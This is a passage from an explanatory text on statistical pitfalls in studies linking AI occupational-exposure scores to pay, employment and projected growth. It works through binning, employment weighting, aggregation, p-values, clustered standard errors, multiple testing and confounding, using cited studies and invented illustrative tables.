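Even for computer programmers, the most exposed occupation at 75 percent, the line predicts only 4.5 points less growth over ten years than for an occupation at zero, or less than half a point a year. In Yin and Ogut's units, projected growth is 0.70 points lower for each standard deviation of exposure, before they reweight the score to the workforce. Dividing −0.70 by the standard deviation of projected growth gives r. If that standard deviation is between 7 and 10 points, r is between −0.10 and −0.07, and exposure accounts for at most 1 percent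 of the variation in projected growth.

The chart that accompanies the finding shows much less scatter because it mostly plots averages. It sorts the occupations into 25 bins of equal size and shows one dot for each bin's average exposure and average projected growth, plus a few individual occupations as examples. With 800 occupations, the invented table with an r of −0.15 would have 32 per bin. Individual occupations typically lie 9.9 points from the line, but averages of 32 typically lie only about 9.9 ÷ √32 = 1.7 points from it. The correlation across the 25 dots would be about −0.65, and r squared would rise from 2 percent to 42 percent, even though the underlying data are the same.

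A binned chart shows whether the average rises steadily, levels off or turns around. It shows almost nothing about how well the score predicts the outcome for a single occupation, which is what a worker looking up a job wants to know. Tomlinson and colleagues draw a faint point for every occupation behind the darker averages, so readers can see both the trend and how widely occupations vary around it.

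Averages can also hide how a group is made up. Mouchel and colleagues sorted workers into five equal groups by the median pay of their occupations. Under the 2023 ratings, average exposure rises at every step, but the share of workers in highly exposed occupations falls twice:

| Pay group | Average exposure | Workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.18 | 4.7% |
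| Second | 0.31 | 33.7% |
| Third | 0.33 | 25.2% |
| Fourth | 0.44 | 40.8% |
| Highest fifth | 0.50 | 34.2% |

The outcome in the projections chart is a forecast. Massenkoff and McCrory write that the government's occupational forecasts have got the direction right but have been little better than extending past trends. A score can therefore correlate with projected growth because it correlates with older trends that BLS carries forward, such as the long decline of clerical work. In the UK the older trend went the other way. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, found that occupations with higher exposure in 2017 gained more employment share by 2023–24 (r = 0.51). Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain much of the gain.

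The projections are also less independent of exposure scores than Massenkoff and McCrory assumed, since Bureau of Labor Statistics staff used such scores, including Eloundou's, to choose which occupations to research. This does not necessarily produce a correlation with the beta score itself, because the staff expected AI to reduce employment in several business and office occupations but to have a mixed effect on computer occupations.

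That difference may partly explain why the beta score shows no relationship. By this measure, language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90 percent in office and administrative support. But BLS projected that office and administrative employment would fall by 3.9 percent from 2024 to 2034, while total employment would rise by 3.1 percent. For computer and mathematical occupations, it projects growth of 7 percent in the 2025–35 edition. These opposite projections at similarly high scores offset each other in the correlation, so readers can infer little about either group from an r near zero here.

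Observed exposure separates the two groups somewhat differently, and much of the slope may depend on one occupation, customer service representatives. They have the second-highest observed exposure and hold a little under 2 percent of all jobs. BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* lists them among the occupations for which it expects limited demand and falling employment. Suppose their score is 70, the average score is 10, and their projected growth is 8 points below average. If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, which is roughly what Yin and Ogut's figure implies, removing this occupation would flatten the slope from −0.6 to about 0. If the standard deviation across workers is 17 points, the slope would still shrink to about −0.4. These assumptions are rough, but they can be replaced with real figures from Anthropic's published scores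 and BLS's published projections. If the slope does depend this heavily on customer service representatives, the association arises partly because the scores and the projections both reflect the use of chatbots to answer customers' questions.

### Counting occupations or counting workers

With equal weights, a correlation describes the list of occupations. With employment weights, it describes the workforce. The two can disagree, as in this invented example:

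| Occupation | Score | Annual pay | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laborers | 0.1 | $40,000 | 1 million |
| Technicians | 0.3 | $60,000 | 1 million |
| Analysts | 0.7 | $100,000 | 1 million |
| Clerks | 0.9 | $40,000 | 3 million |

If each occupation counts once, r is 0.26, and exposed occupations seem to pay better. If each worker counts once, r is −0.06.

Tomlinson and colleagues found a similar but less extreme effect in real data. Weighted by employment, the correlation between their Copilot score and pay is 0.13. Unweighted, the correlation is 0.17 for the half of the score that covers what users were trying to do and 0.32 for the half that covers what the AI did for them. The difference comes mainly from large sales and office occupations with fairly low pay and high scores. They suggest that weighting occupations equally may partly explain the strong links between exposure and pay in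 earlier work, including that of Felten and of Eloundou.

They prefer employment weights because the boundaries between occupations are somewhat arbitrary. The classification has separate occupations for short-order, restaurant, cafeteria and fast-food cooks, but only one for maids and housekeeping cleaners. With equal weights, cooks count four times and housekeeping cleaners once. If an agency merged the four cook occupations, an unweighted correlation would change even though nobody's job had changed.

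Employment weights suit a claim about workers, such as "people in exposed jobs earn more". Equal weights suit a question about kinds of work, such as whether work that involves a lot of writing tends to be both exposed and well paid. For that question, a job with 3,000 workers is as good an example as one with 3 million, provided its data are reliable.

Weighting also has a drawback, because a few very large occupations then dominate. When Tomlinson and colleagues grouped occupations into bins by pay, the weighted averages fluctuated more than the unweighted ones. They attributed this to a small number of very large occupations, whose scores contain errors, as all the scores do. An error in the score for retail salespeople can noticeably change a weighted correlation, while the same error for historians barely affects it. When the weighted and unweighted correlations differ, as 0.13 and 0.32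 do, it helps to find out which large occupations are responsible before choosing which figure to headline.

### Averaging occupations into major groups

Many charts show 22 dots, one for each civilian major group, because 800 are hard to label. This usually raises the correlation. Mouchel and colleagues calculated the same comparisons with observed exposure at both levels:

| Score compared with observed exposure | r across 756 occupations | r across 22 major groups |
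|---|---|---|
| 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | 0.640 | 0.872 |
| New index, no background material, plain average | 0.602 | 0.802 |
| New index, no background material, calibrated | 0.635 | 0.855 |
| New index, background material, plain average | 0.662 | 0.879 |
| New index, background material, calibrated | 0.686 | 0.897 |

Averaging occupations within groups raises r squared for the 2023 ratings from 41 percent to 76 percent. Within each group, some occupations have more Claude usage than their rating suggests and others have less. These differences largely cancel in the average, leaving the contrast between kinds of work that differ a lot, such as programming and construction. The higher r squared does not mean the scores describe a particular occupation any better.

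So an r from one study's 22 groups is not comparable with an r from another's 750 occupations. In this table, the weakest of the five scores has an r of 0.80 across groups, which is higher than the strongest score's 0.69 across occupations. Mouchel and colleagues also note that 22 points leave wide margins of uncertainty around each coefficient.

Averaging occupations into groups can raise r, but it can also hide a real relationship that exists within groups and not between them. Suppose AI reduces demand for the most exposed occupations in every major group and increases it for the less exposed ones, and all 22 groups end up with the same average growth. The correlation would be clearly negative across occupations but undefined across groups, because average growth would not vary.

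Exposure scores vary widely within major groups. In the Copilot data, personal care and service occupations average 0.18, but hairdressers and other personal appearance workers in that group average 0.06, and tour and travel guides average 0.32, which is higher than the average of any major group. Sales averages 0.29, with sales supervisors at 0.14 and sales representatives for services at 0.35. A chart of major groups would show travel guides and hairdressers with the same exposure.

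### From occupations to the people in them

A correlation across occupations need not hold across the individuals in them. The sociologist William S. Robinson made this point about groups in general in 1950, using figures from the 1930 US census. Across the states, the share of foreign-born residents and the share of people who could not read had a correlation of −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Across individuals the correlation was +0.12, meaning that immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate. The signs differ because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population read well.

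Robinson also showed that averaging over larger groups can strengthen a correlation. At a time when many states denied Black children decent schools, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 across individuals, 0.77 across states and 0.95 across the country's nine census divisions.

The same can happen with AI exposure. Lawyers have more exposed work than cleaners and earn more, so exposure and pay rise together. But among lawyers, a junior who drafts documents all day may have more exposed work than a partner who spends the day with clients, yet earn far less. The occupation table has only one row for lawyers, so it cannot show this difference.

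Studying differences within an occupation requires a score for each person's job. Henseke, Davies and colleagues built one for Britain from the Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers rate how important each of up to 44 general tasks is in their job, from writing long documents to carrying heavy objects. For each task in each of 25 broad occupation groups, a language model estimated the probability that AI could save at least 25 percent of the time. Each worker's score is the average of these estimates, with more weight on the tasks the worker rated as more important. Two people with the same occupation code can therefore get different scores if they do different tasks.

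In 2023–24 the average score was 0.40, and most workers were between 0.23 and 0.51. Occupations capture most of the differences in exposure by this measure, since older scores that give everyone in an occupation the same value explained about 82 percent of the variation between workers. Differences within occupations can therefore account for at most about 18 percent, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.05, compared with 0.11 for all workers.

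The true differences within occupations are probably larger. The method gives a task the same rating for everyone in one of the 25 broad groups, so it captures which tasks matter to a worker but not how the worker does them. Two accountants who both rate "writing" as essential are treated the same, even if one writes standard letters and the other writes expert opinions for a court. The 44 tasks also account for only about a third of working hours.

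A worker's occupation predicts AI use almost as well as the worker's own exposure score. A worker whose own score was one standard deviation higher was about 12 percentage points more likely to report using AI. When Henseke and colleagues replaced each worker's score with the average score of the others in the same occupation, the difference was still 10 points. But individual use still varies widely among workers in highly exposed jobs. In the first half of 2024, an estimated 48 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs used AI at work, compared with about 7 percent in the least exposed fifth, so about half of the workers in the most exposed jobs were not using it. Use has probably grown since then.

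Pay is a better test of whether the pattern across occupations also holds within them, and in Britain the pattern held. Henseke and colleagues compared workers in the same occupation in 2017, adjusting for education, region, industry and other differences. Jobs that scored 0.05 higher paid about 13 percent more per hour. The lawyers in the example above may be an exception, or the survey may be too coarse to detect them, since its 44 tasks do not distinguish a partner's writing from a junior's.

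## Reading a very small p-value in a long list of occupations

Correlations across occupations often come with a p-value, such as 0.006, or with stars that stand for one. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if exposure and the outcome had no association and the test's assumptions held. It depends on the number of occupations as much as on the strength of the correlation. The usual calculation also treats occupations as independent observations, which they rarely are.

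### How the number of rows drives the p-value

The standard test combines the correlation coefficient r with the number of occupations n:

t = r × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − r²))

The result, t, is the number of standard errors between r and zero. With several hundred occupations, a t above 1.96 or below -1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05.

| r | t, 750 occupations | p-value | t, 22 major groups | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
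| 0.05 | 1.37 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 0.07 | 1.92 | 0.055 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 0.10 | 2.75 | 0.006 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 5.58 | 0.00000003 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

With 750 occupations, a correlation (r) of 0.072 is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. An r of 0.20 has a p-value of about 3 in 100 million, even though exposure accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in the outcome. With 22 major groups, r has to reach 0.42 to be significant at that level, so a large p-value is weak evidence that there is no association. If r is 0.30, for example, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.64, which is consistent with both no association and a strong one.

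Even smaller correlations are significant when each row is a person, because there are usually far more rows. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, studied the first jobs of 1,258,068 US graduates. In a sample that large, an r of 0.002 is significant. Before ChatGPT, graduates with one standard deviation more coursework on AI-exposed tasks had job searches 0.005 standard deviations longer. That coefficient has three stars, as does nearly every other in the main table, but the paper treats it as no meaningful association. Because significance alone "discriminates poorly between findings" in such a large sample, Frank and colleagues also give the results as percentages of salary and days of job search, and repeat the analysis on random samples of 50,000 graduates.

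Papers use different scales for significance stars, so readers need to check the footnote. Two stars mean a p-value below 0.01 in Frank and colleagues' paper but below 0.05 in Yin and Ogut's.

The formula for t can also be used to check the significance stars in published tables. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, correlates seven exposure scores with the logarithm of median pay. The weakest correlation, for a 2018 score of how suitable tasks are for machine learning, is −0.074. It has two stars, which in this paper mean a p-value below 0.01. With 750 occupations, the p-value would be about 0.04, and getting it below 0.01 would take about 1,200 rows. The SOC has only 867 detailed occupations. A crosswalk may have listed some occupations more than once, or the stars may be wrong. Either way, this score accounts for half a percent of the variation in pay.

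### What a small p-value leaves open

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) found a "small but statistically meaningful positive correlation" between exposure and income in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, an Equitable Growth working paper. Their score is an occupation's share of all Claude conversations, with more weight on tasks that workers perform often. They combined 708 O\*NET occupations into 415 Census occupations and compared the scores with hourly pay in the 2024 CPS, adjusting for workers' characteristics and the content of their jobs. One percent more exposure predicts 0.5 percent higher pay.

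It is hard to tell from this whether the association is small. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns describe a model in which both exposure and pay are in logarithms. Taken literally, this means an occupation with twice the exposure of another would pay about 41 percent more, a very large difference. If "one percent" instead means one percentage point of all Claude conversations, software developers, with 7.2 percent of the conversations, would earn about 3.6 percent more than workers in an occupation with none, a small difference. The p-value could be the same under both readings.

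Their second model splits exposure into use that assists people and use that replaces their effort. Pay rises by 2.5 percent for each 1 percent increase in assisting use and falls by 2.3 percent for each 1 percent increase in replacing use. Taken literally, this means that doubling assisting use alone would multiply pay by 5.7, so either the literal reading is wrong or the model is badly off. The two kinds of use tend to be high in the same occupations. Large coefficients with opposite signs are common when two predictors are very highly correlated, because the estimates then depend on the few occupations where the two differ.

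Statistical significance also doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. Postsecondary teachers have by far the highest score, 20 percent, mostly because the Census category pools 37 O\*NET occupations and the method adds up their shares. Individually, those shares range from 0.3 to 1.2 percent. A score that partly measures how many O\*NET occupations fall into a Census category can still correlate with pay, with an equally small p-value.

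The working paper also switches from the word "predicts" to writing about the "effect" of AI on wages. The regression compares different occupations in the same year, so even a p-value of one in a billion would not show that AI caused the wage differences. Programmers, for example, earned more than cashiers long before Claude existed.

### What "chance" means when nearly every occupation is in the list

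In an opinion poll, chance determines who is sampled, but its role is less clear in a table that already contains almost every occupation. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, raise the same problem for data on all 50 US states. A researcher who has data on every state can calculate the difference in average outcomes between two groups of states exactly, so its standard error should be zero.

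On this view, the statement "more exposed occupations paid more in May 2025" needs no p-value. Its uncertainty comes from errors in the wage survey, errors in the scores and missing rows. A standard correction for missing rows multiplies the variance by the share of the population that the researcher did not observe. With 750 of 867 occupations observed, the standard error shrinks to about 37 percent of its usual size. The correction assumes that the missing occupations are a random selection, which they usually aren't.

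Most researchers nevertheless report ordinary standard errors, which make sense if the existing occupations are a sample from an imaginary larger population, called a superpopulation. Abadie and colleagues object that researchers should decide what their question is about before they choose a method. Still, imagining a superpopulation can be reasonable. Someone who wants to know whether exposed occupations tend to grow more slowly cares about more than one edition of one table, and last year's growth figures reflect many chance events that would have turned out differently in another year. The imaginary population is much harder to defend for a plain description of current pay.

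Abadie and colleagues propose a different source of uncertainty for causal questions, which is that some outcomes can't be observed. A state either has a minimum wage above the federal one or doesn't, so nobody can see what its average earnings would have been in the other case. Likewise, even a complete employment table doesn't show how many customer service representatives there would be without AI. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) makes the same point with the example of a grocery store that has scanner data on every purchase.

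The p-value is then the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect and chance had decided which occupations became exposed. But exposure depends on the work itself, which is why translators are exposed and roofers are not. Unless a researcher can argue that exposure was as good as random among otherwise similar occupations, the calculation assumes a random assignment that never happened.

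### Occupations in the same group are not separate evidence

Suppose we accept the imaginary population and ask whether exposed occupations tend to grow more slowly. The formula for t still assumes that each occupation is an independent draw from that population. Billing, payroll and file clerks have similar tasks and so similar scores. They also tend to grow or shrink together, because the same office software and business cycle affect all of them. If one clerical occupation grows more slowly than its exposure score predicts, the others probably do too.

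Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give an approximation for how much this matters. The ordinary variance of the slope needs multiplying by

1 + ρx × ρu × (N − 1)

where N is the number of occupations per group, ρx is the correlation of scores within a group, and ρu is the correlation of the errors, the part of the outcome that the score does not predict.

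With 750 occupations in 22 major groups, the average group has about 34 occupations (N). If ρx is 0.5 and ρu is 0.3 (both invented), the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 33 = 5.95, and the standard error by the square root of that, 2.44. For an r of 0.10, t falls from 2.75 under the simple formula to 1.13, and the p-value rises from 0.006 to about 0.27. The 750 occupations carry about as much information as 126 independent ones, and r has to reach about 0.17 instead of 0.07 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

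The factor is larger when the groups differ in size. Cameron and Miller then replace N − 1 with the average group size minus 1, plus the variance of the group sizes divided by their average. If the sizes of the 22 groups have a standard deviation of 24, the factor becomes 8.5 and t falls to 0.94.

No adjustment is necessary if either correlation is zero. If scores were no more alike within groups than between them, it wouldn't matter how similar outcomes were within groups. Real exposure scores are much more alike within groups, because the differences between office work and construction account for much of their variation.

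### Clustered standard errors and their weak point

Researchers rarely know ρx and ρu, so they usually compute clustered standard errors, which allow for any pattern of similarity within a group. For each occupation, the calculation multiplies the difference between its score and the average score by the residual, which is the difference between its outcome and the fitted line. The ordinary robust formula squares each product and adds up the squares, while the clustered formula adds up the products within each group before squaring the group totals.

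If four occupations have products of 1, 1, −1 and −1, the sum of their squares is 4. If the first two are in one group and the last two in another, the group totals are 2 and −2, and the sum of their squares is 8. Clustering doubles the estimated variance here because the products within each group have the same sign. If each group instead had one 1 and one −1, the totals would be zero, and clustering would reduce the estimated variance.

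The method works because errors in individual group totals average out over many groups. With 22 groups they average out less, and two or three large groups can supply most of the total. The standard errors then tend to be too small, so results come out as significant too often. Cameron and Miller write that "few" can mean fewer than 20 clusters or fewer than 50, depending on the data. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, add that the problem can arise even with many clusters.

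A partial remedy is to require a larger t. With 22 clusters, the usual threshold for the 5 percent level is 2.08 instead of 1.96. Yu uses the larger threshold and still calls the result an approximation. Another partial remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which generates many artificial datasets by randomly flipping the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together, then checks how unusual the real t is among the t values from those datasets.

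Smaller clusters are more numerous but may miss some of the similarity between occupations. The SOC has 98 minor groups, with about eight occupations each, but clerks in two different minor groups can still have the same bad year. Cameron and Miller advise clustering at broader and broader levels until the standard errors stop changing much, and being wary once there are few clusters. For a table of occupations, this means reporting the standard error unclustered, clustered by minor group and clustered by major group. The choice doesn't matter if the three are close, but readers should know if the last is three times the first.

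### Millions of records, a few hundred scores

Studies that attach exposure scores to individual survey records have very large samples, but everyone in an occupation gets the same score. Moulton (1990), in *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables*, warned about merging figures for whole industries, occupations or places with records of individual workers. Cameron and Miller retell his example, which used 18,946 workers in 49 states and variables measured by state. The regression errors of workers in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032. But each state had an average of 387 workers, who all shared the same value of each state variable (ρx = 1). This made the variance of the estimates 13.3 times what the ordinary formula gives, so the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the ordinary ones. The sample gave about as much information on the effects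 of those variables as 1,400 independent workers would.

More records per occupation help only up to a point. Say that 3 percent of the variance in workers' outcomes comes from things everyone in the occupation shares, and 97 percent from individual differences. On a scale where the total is 100, the variance of an occupation's average is

3 + 97 ÷ number of workers

That is 3.97 with 100 workers, 3.10 with 1,000 and 3.00 with 100,000. The last 99,000 records add almost nothing. *Error Components in Grouped Data* argues for the same reason that giving large groups more weight is usually no way to gain precision. (Weighting by employment in order to describe the workforce is a separate matter.)

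This matters for Yin and Ogut's comparison of ten usage-based scores. They have 13.1 million survey records but only 553 occupations, or about 24,000 records per occupation, and they cluster their standard errors by state. That allows for what workers in the same state have in common, but not for what paralegals in different states have in common, even though the score varies by occupation. With the score closest to Anthropic's, the estimated fall in employment is 0.139 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.035. If clustering by occupation doubled that standard error, the estimate would be only just significant at the 5 percent level, and if it tripled it, the estimate would not be significant. Yin and Ogut also tried a wild cluster bootstrap, which changed little, but it too used states as the clusters. These p-values determine the significance stars in their tables, but they don't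 affect the main point, that the estimate depends on which platform supplies the score.

The same problem is less obvious in data on counties and cities. A county's AI exposure is normally the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by how many people work in each. Economists call this a shift-share variable. Three thousand counties have three thousand different exposure values, but all are weighted averages of the same few hundred scores.

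Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, tested what this does to p-values. They took real changes in employment and wages from 2000 to 2007 in 722 US commuting zones (local labour markets), along with each zone's real mix of industries. They then generated random shocks for 396 manufacturing industries and calculated each zone's exposure to them. Because the shocks were random, a 5 percent test should have found an effect about 5 percent of the time. Over 30,000 rounds, the tests found an effect on the employment rate 48.5 percent of the time with ordinary robust standard errors and 38.1 percent of the time with clustering by state. In the worst case, the rate was about 55 percent.

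Zones with similar industries are also affected by the same other shocks to those industries, even when they are far apart. In a study of AI exposure, for example, clustering by state treats San Jose and Seattle as unrelated, even though they employ many of the same kinds of workers and a slump in software hiring hits both. Adão and colleagues therefore developed standard errors that in effect cluster by industry. In a well-known study of Chinese import competition, these widened the confidence intervals by 23 to 66 percent, although the effects remained significant. In another application the intervals hardly changed, so a study that ignores this problem hasn't necessarily reached the wrong conclusion.

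Anyone with the data can run a similar test on an occupation table by replacing the exposure scores with new random numbers a thousand times, running the same regression each time and counting how often the p-value is below 0.05. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) uses such simulations to compare ways of calculating standard errors. The random scores have to resemble the real ones, so occupations in the same group should get similar numbers. Shuffling the real scores among all occupations would destroy that similarity and make almost any standard error look adequate. With the invented correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, about 42 percent of the regressions would appear significant if the researcher ignored the groups.

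### Many outcomes and many scores

Someone who compares five exposure scores with eight outcomes runs 40 tests. If none of the associations were real and the p-values were correct, two of the 40 would still fall below 0.05 on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87 percent. Tests on the same occupations are not independent, so false positives tend to occur together. For example, significant results for pay, hourly pay and annual pay may all come from the same chance pattern in the data.

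Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 percent or less. It sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. Suppose the five smallest of 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0015, 0.03 and 0.04:

| p-value | Multiplied by | Result | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
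| 0.0004 | 40 | 0.016 | Yes |
| 0.0011 | 39 | 0.043 | Yes |
| 0.0015 | 38 | 0.057 | No, so stop here |
| 0.03 | 37 | above 1 | No |
| 0.04 | 36 | above 1 | No |

Two of the five associations remain significant after the correction. The correction doesn't fix errors in the original p-values, so clustering has to come first. If a p-value is a million times too small, multiplying it by 40 still leaves it 25,000 times too small.

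Yin and Ogut compared two rankings of occupations, one by Claude usage and one by employment, on 15 outcomes ranging from wages to smoking. Five outcomes differed significantly, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Even so, they rightly caution against treating the five as independent findings and emphasize the pattern they share, that Claude's users come from better-paid and healthier occupations.

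Correction only works if readers know how many tests the researcher ran. A researcher who tries 40 combinations and publishes the best three may not remember the other 37 as tests, because changing a cutoff or swapping one score for another feels like tidying up. Publishing every combination, in an appendix if necessary, solves this and often shows something that no correction would. For instance, Yin and Ogut's estimates for projected job growth have opposite signs with the Copilot and ChatGPT scores, and both have three stars.

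The number of rows can also overstate the evidence behind the ChatGPT estimate, which has 1,112 observations but at most 22 different exposure scores, one per major group. With about 50 rows per score, a correlation of 0.1 between errors within a group would raise the variance of the estimate about sixfold.

### What to print beside the p-value

Readers need the size of the association in units they can picture, and a range for it, and "p < 0.001" gives neither. For example, the slope of −0.70 points of projected growth for each standard deviation of observed exposure has a standard error of 0.18 in Yin and Ogut's replication, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −1.05 to −0.35. Even at −1.05, projected growth would be about a tenth of a point lower per year for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed.

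The interval should come from the standard error the researcher trusts most. In an invented table of 750 occupations, exposure scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, projected growth has a standard deviation of 10 points, and r is −0.10. The slope is −0.5 points of growth for every 0.1 of exposure. Treating occupations as independent gives an interval from −0.86 to −0.14 and a p-value of 0.006. Clustering by the 22 major groups, with the sixfold variance and the threshold of 2.08, widens the interval to −1.4 to +0.4. The researcher could report this as: "Occupations that score 0.1 higher have projected ten-year growth about 0.5 points lower (95 percent interval −1.4 to +0.4; 750 occupations, standard errors clustered by 22 major groups; one of 40 combinations of score and outcome, all in the appendix)."

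## Adding control variables to a cross-occupation regression

Better-paid occupations tend to have higher exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues reported this in 2023 for both human and GPT-4 ratings, and it remains the best-known result of joining scores to wages. The pattern is easy to see in O\*NET's Job Zones, five levels that group occupations by the education, experience and training they require:

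| Job Zone | Examples | Median annual pay | Average beta score, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dishwashers, floor sanders | $30,230 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Orderlies, tellers | $38,215 | 0.16 |
| 3 | Electricians, medical assistants | $54,815 | 0.26 |
| 4 | Graphic designers, database administrators | $77,345 | 0.47 |
| 5 | Lawyers, pharmacists | $81,980 | 0.43 |

Schooling and the amount of reading, writing and analysis also rise from one Job Zone to the next. To find out whether exposure itself goes with higher pay, a researcher has to compare occupations that are alike in these other respects, usually by adding control variables, which are extra variables that the regression holds constant.

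The pattern also depends on the score. In *AI and jobs*, the correlation with the logarithm of median pay is 0.54 for the score of Felten and colleagues, 0.42 for Eloundou's and 0.27 for Webb's, but −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates, which put data entry keyers and telemarketers at the top. Newer scores can disagree too. In *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), graduates with regular salaried jobs in India earned about 22 percent more a month if their occupation was one standard deviation higher on the AIOE. With a score from the International Labour Organization, the difference was about 5 percent and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earnings rose with that score up to about one standard deviation above the average and then fell. The paper's explanation is that some occupations are exposed because they need high-level abilities, which pay well, and others because they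 involve routine tasks, which don't.

### How an omitted characteristic creates a correlation

A confounder affects both the score and the outcome. When the outcome is pay, the obvious candidate is a job's cognitive content, meaning how much it relies on abilities such as reading comprehension and reasoning. Office and professional work paid more than manual work long before chatbots existed, and it is also the work for which language models are most useful.

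The size of the resulting error has a simple formula. If a regression leaves out the confounder, then

slope without the control = b + c × d

where b is the slope of exposure with the control included, c is the slope of the control, and d is how much the control rises when exposure rises by one unit. The product c × d is the omitted-variable bias. If every variable is in standard deviations, d is just the correlation between the score and the control.

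Suppose that, at equal cognitive content, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed pays 0.1 standard deviations less. Cognitive content raises pay by 0.6, and its correlation with the score is 0.85. The slope without the control is then

−0.1 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.41

The raw correlation between exposure and pay is clearly positive, but the association is negative among occupations with the same cognitive content. In Eloundou and colleagues' data, log average pay has a standard deviation of 0.45 across occupations. Given that spread, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another pays about 20 percent more in the raw comparison, and about 4 percent less when the two have the same cognitive content.

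The calculation also works in reverse, from three correlations to the adjusted slope:

adjusted slope = (r of score and pay − r of score and control × r of control and pay) ÷ (1 − r of score and control, squared)

In the example, cognitive content has a raw correlation with pay of 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.515. The adjusted slope is (0.41 − 0.85 × 0.515) ÷ (1 − 0.7225) = −0.1, which matches the −0.1 in the first calculation.

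A control variable removes only the confounding it measures. If random error made up 20 percent of the variance in the cognitive index, its correlations would shrink by about a tenth, to 0.76 with the exposure score and 0.46 with pay, and the adjusted slope would be +0.14. A researcher who reported that exposure still predicts higher pay "after controlling for cognitive content" would have the wrong sign because of the random error in the index.

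### The pay association after controlling for cognitive content

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, which Sudhanshu Rai posted in July 2026, applies this kind of control to real scores. Rai compared each of three scores (the AIOE, GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and Webb's patent score) across 773 occupations with indexes of cognitive and manual ability and a standard measure of how routine a job's tasks are.

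| Correlation with | AIOE | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Manual ability | −0.91 | −0.83 |
| Routine task intensity | −0.33 | −0.30 |

The AIOE and GPT-4's ratings have a correlation of 0.86. Both are associated with higher pay in the raw data, but with lower pay once the regression controls for cognitive content. Controlling for routine work barely changes the raw associations. Rai also examined a much-cited pattern in which the pay of exposed and unexposed occupations diverged before ChatGPT. That divergence shrinks to nearly zero with the cognitive control.

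By the formula above, the adjusted slope turns negative when the control's correlation with pay exceeds the score's correlation with pay divided by the score's correlation with the control. With the scores' pay correlations from *AI and jobs*, the control's correlation with pay has to exceed only 0.54 ÷ 0.85 = 0.64 for the AIOE and 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 0.60 for the Eloundou score. These thresholds are approximate because the inputs come from two different sets of occupations.

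Rai concludes that the two scores largely measure cognitive task content under a new name. Another result supports this for the AIOE, which adds up separate exposure scores for ten or more AI applications. A single factor accounts for about 88 percent of the variation in those scores, so an occupation's position hardly depends on the application. The scores ought to differ more across applications if the AIOE measured what each technology can do.

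Webb's patent-based score behaves differently. It has almost no correlation with the other two scores (0.03 and −0.03) and a weak one with cognitive content (0.13), and its modest positive association with pay doesn't reverse when cognitive content is added as a control. Because the score's correlation with pay (0.27) is larger than its correlation with cognitive content, the slope would stay positive however strongly cognitive content and pay were correlated. The result is therefore little evidence in favour of the score, and Rai leaves open whether it is a sound measure of exposure at all.

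The 0.85 correlation can also be read as partly a sign that the AIOE measures the right thing. Language models work on text, code and reasoning, so a sound exposure score should follow cognitive content closely and rate lawyers above roofers. On this reading, controlling for cognitive content removes most of what the score was meant to capture. It leaves 1 − 0.85² = 28 percent of the AIOE's variance. Some of that reflects real differences in exposure, such as between two equally cognitive jobs when AI can do only one of them, and some is error in the ratings.

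*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) finds that one dimension accounts for 62 percent of the variation in eleven exposure measures across 207 occupations, and labels it "general cognitive AI relevance". A second dimension, which separates AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them, accounts for 15 percent. This kind of analysis cannot show whether the first dimension is AI exposure that happens to resemble cognitive work or cognitive work that raters have mistaken for AI exposure.

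Espinal Maya also argues that a score's errors are unrelated to pay if the instructions to the AI rater never mention pay or employment. But a rater that scores all thinking jobs slightly too high would still produce errors that correlate with pay, because those jobs tend to pay more.

Whether to control for an occupation's cognitive content depends on the question. Estimating whether AI has already raised or lowered pay requires the control, because cognitive work paid more before AI could do any of it. A regression meant to show whether AI will mostly affect well-paid people should omit it, because the relevant figure is what exposed workers actually earn. Controlling for cognitive content would remove part of the pay difference between lawyers and cleaners, for example.

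### Comparing occupations within the same major group

Many researchers don't try to list every difference between office work and construction. They add major-group fixed effects, which give each major group its own baseline. This is the same as subtracting the group's average from each occupation's score and outcome before fitting the line. In this invented example, it changes the sign:

| Occupation | Major group | Score | Annual pay |
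|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks | Food service | 0.1 | $36,000 |
| Counter clerks | Food service | 0.3 | $32,000 |
| Auditors | Finance | 0.7 | $92,000 |
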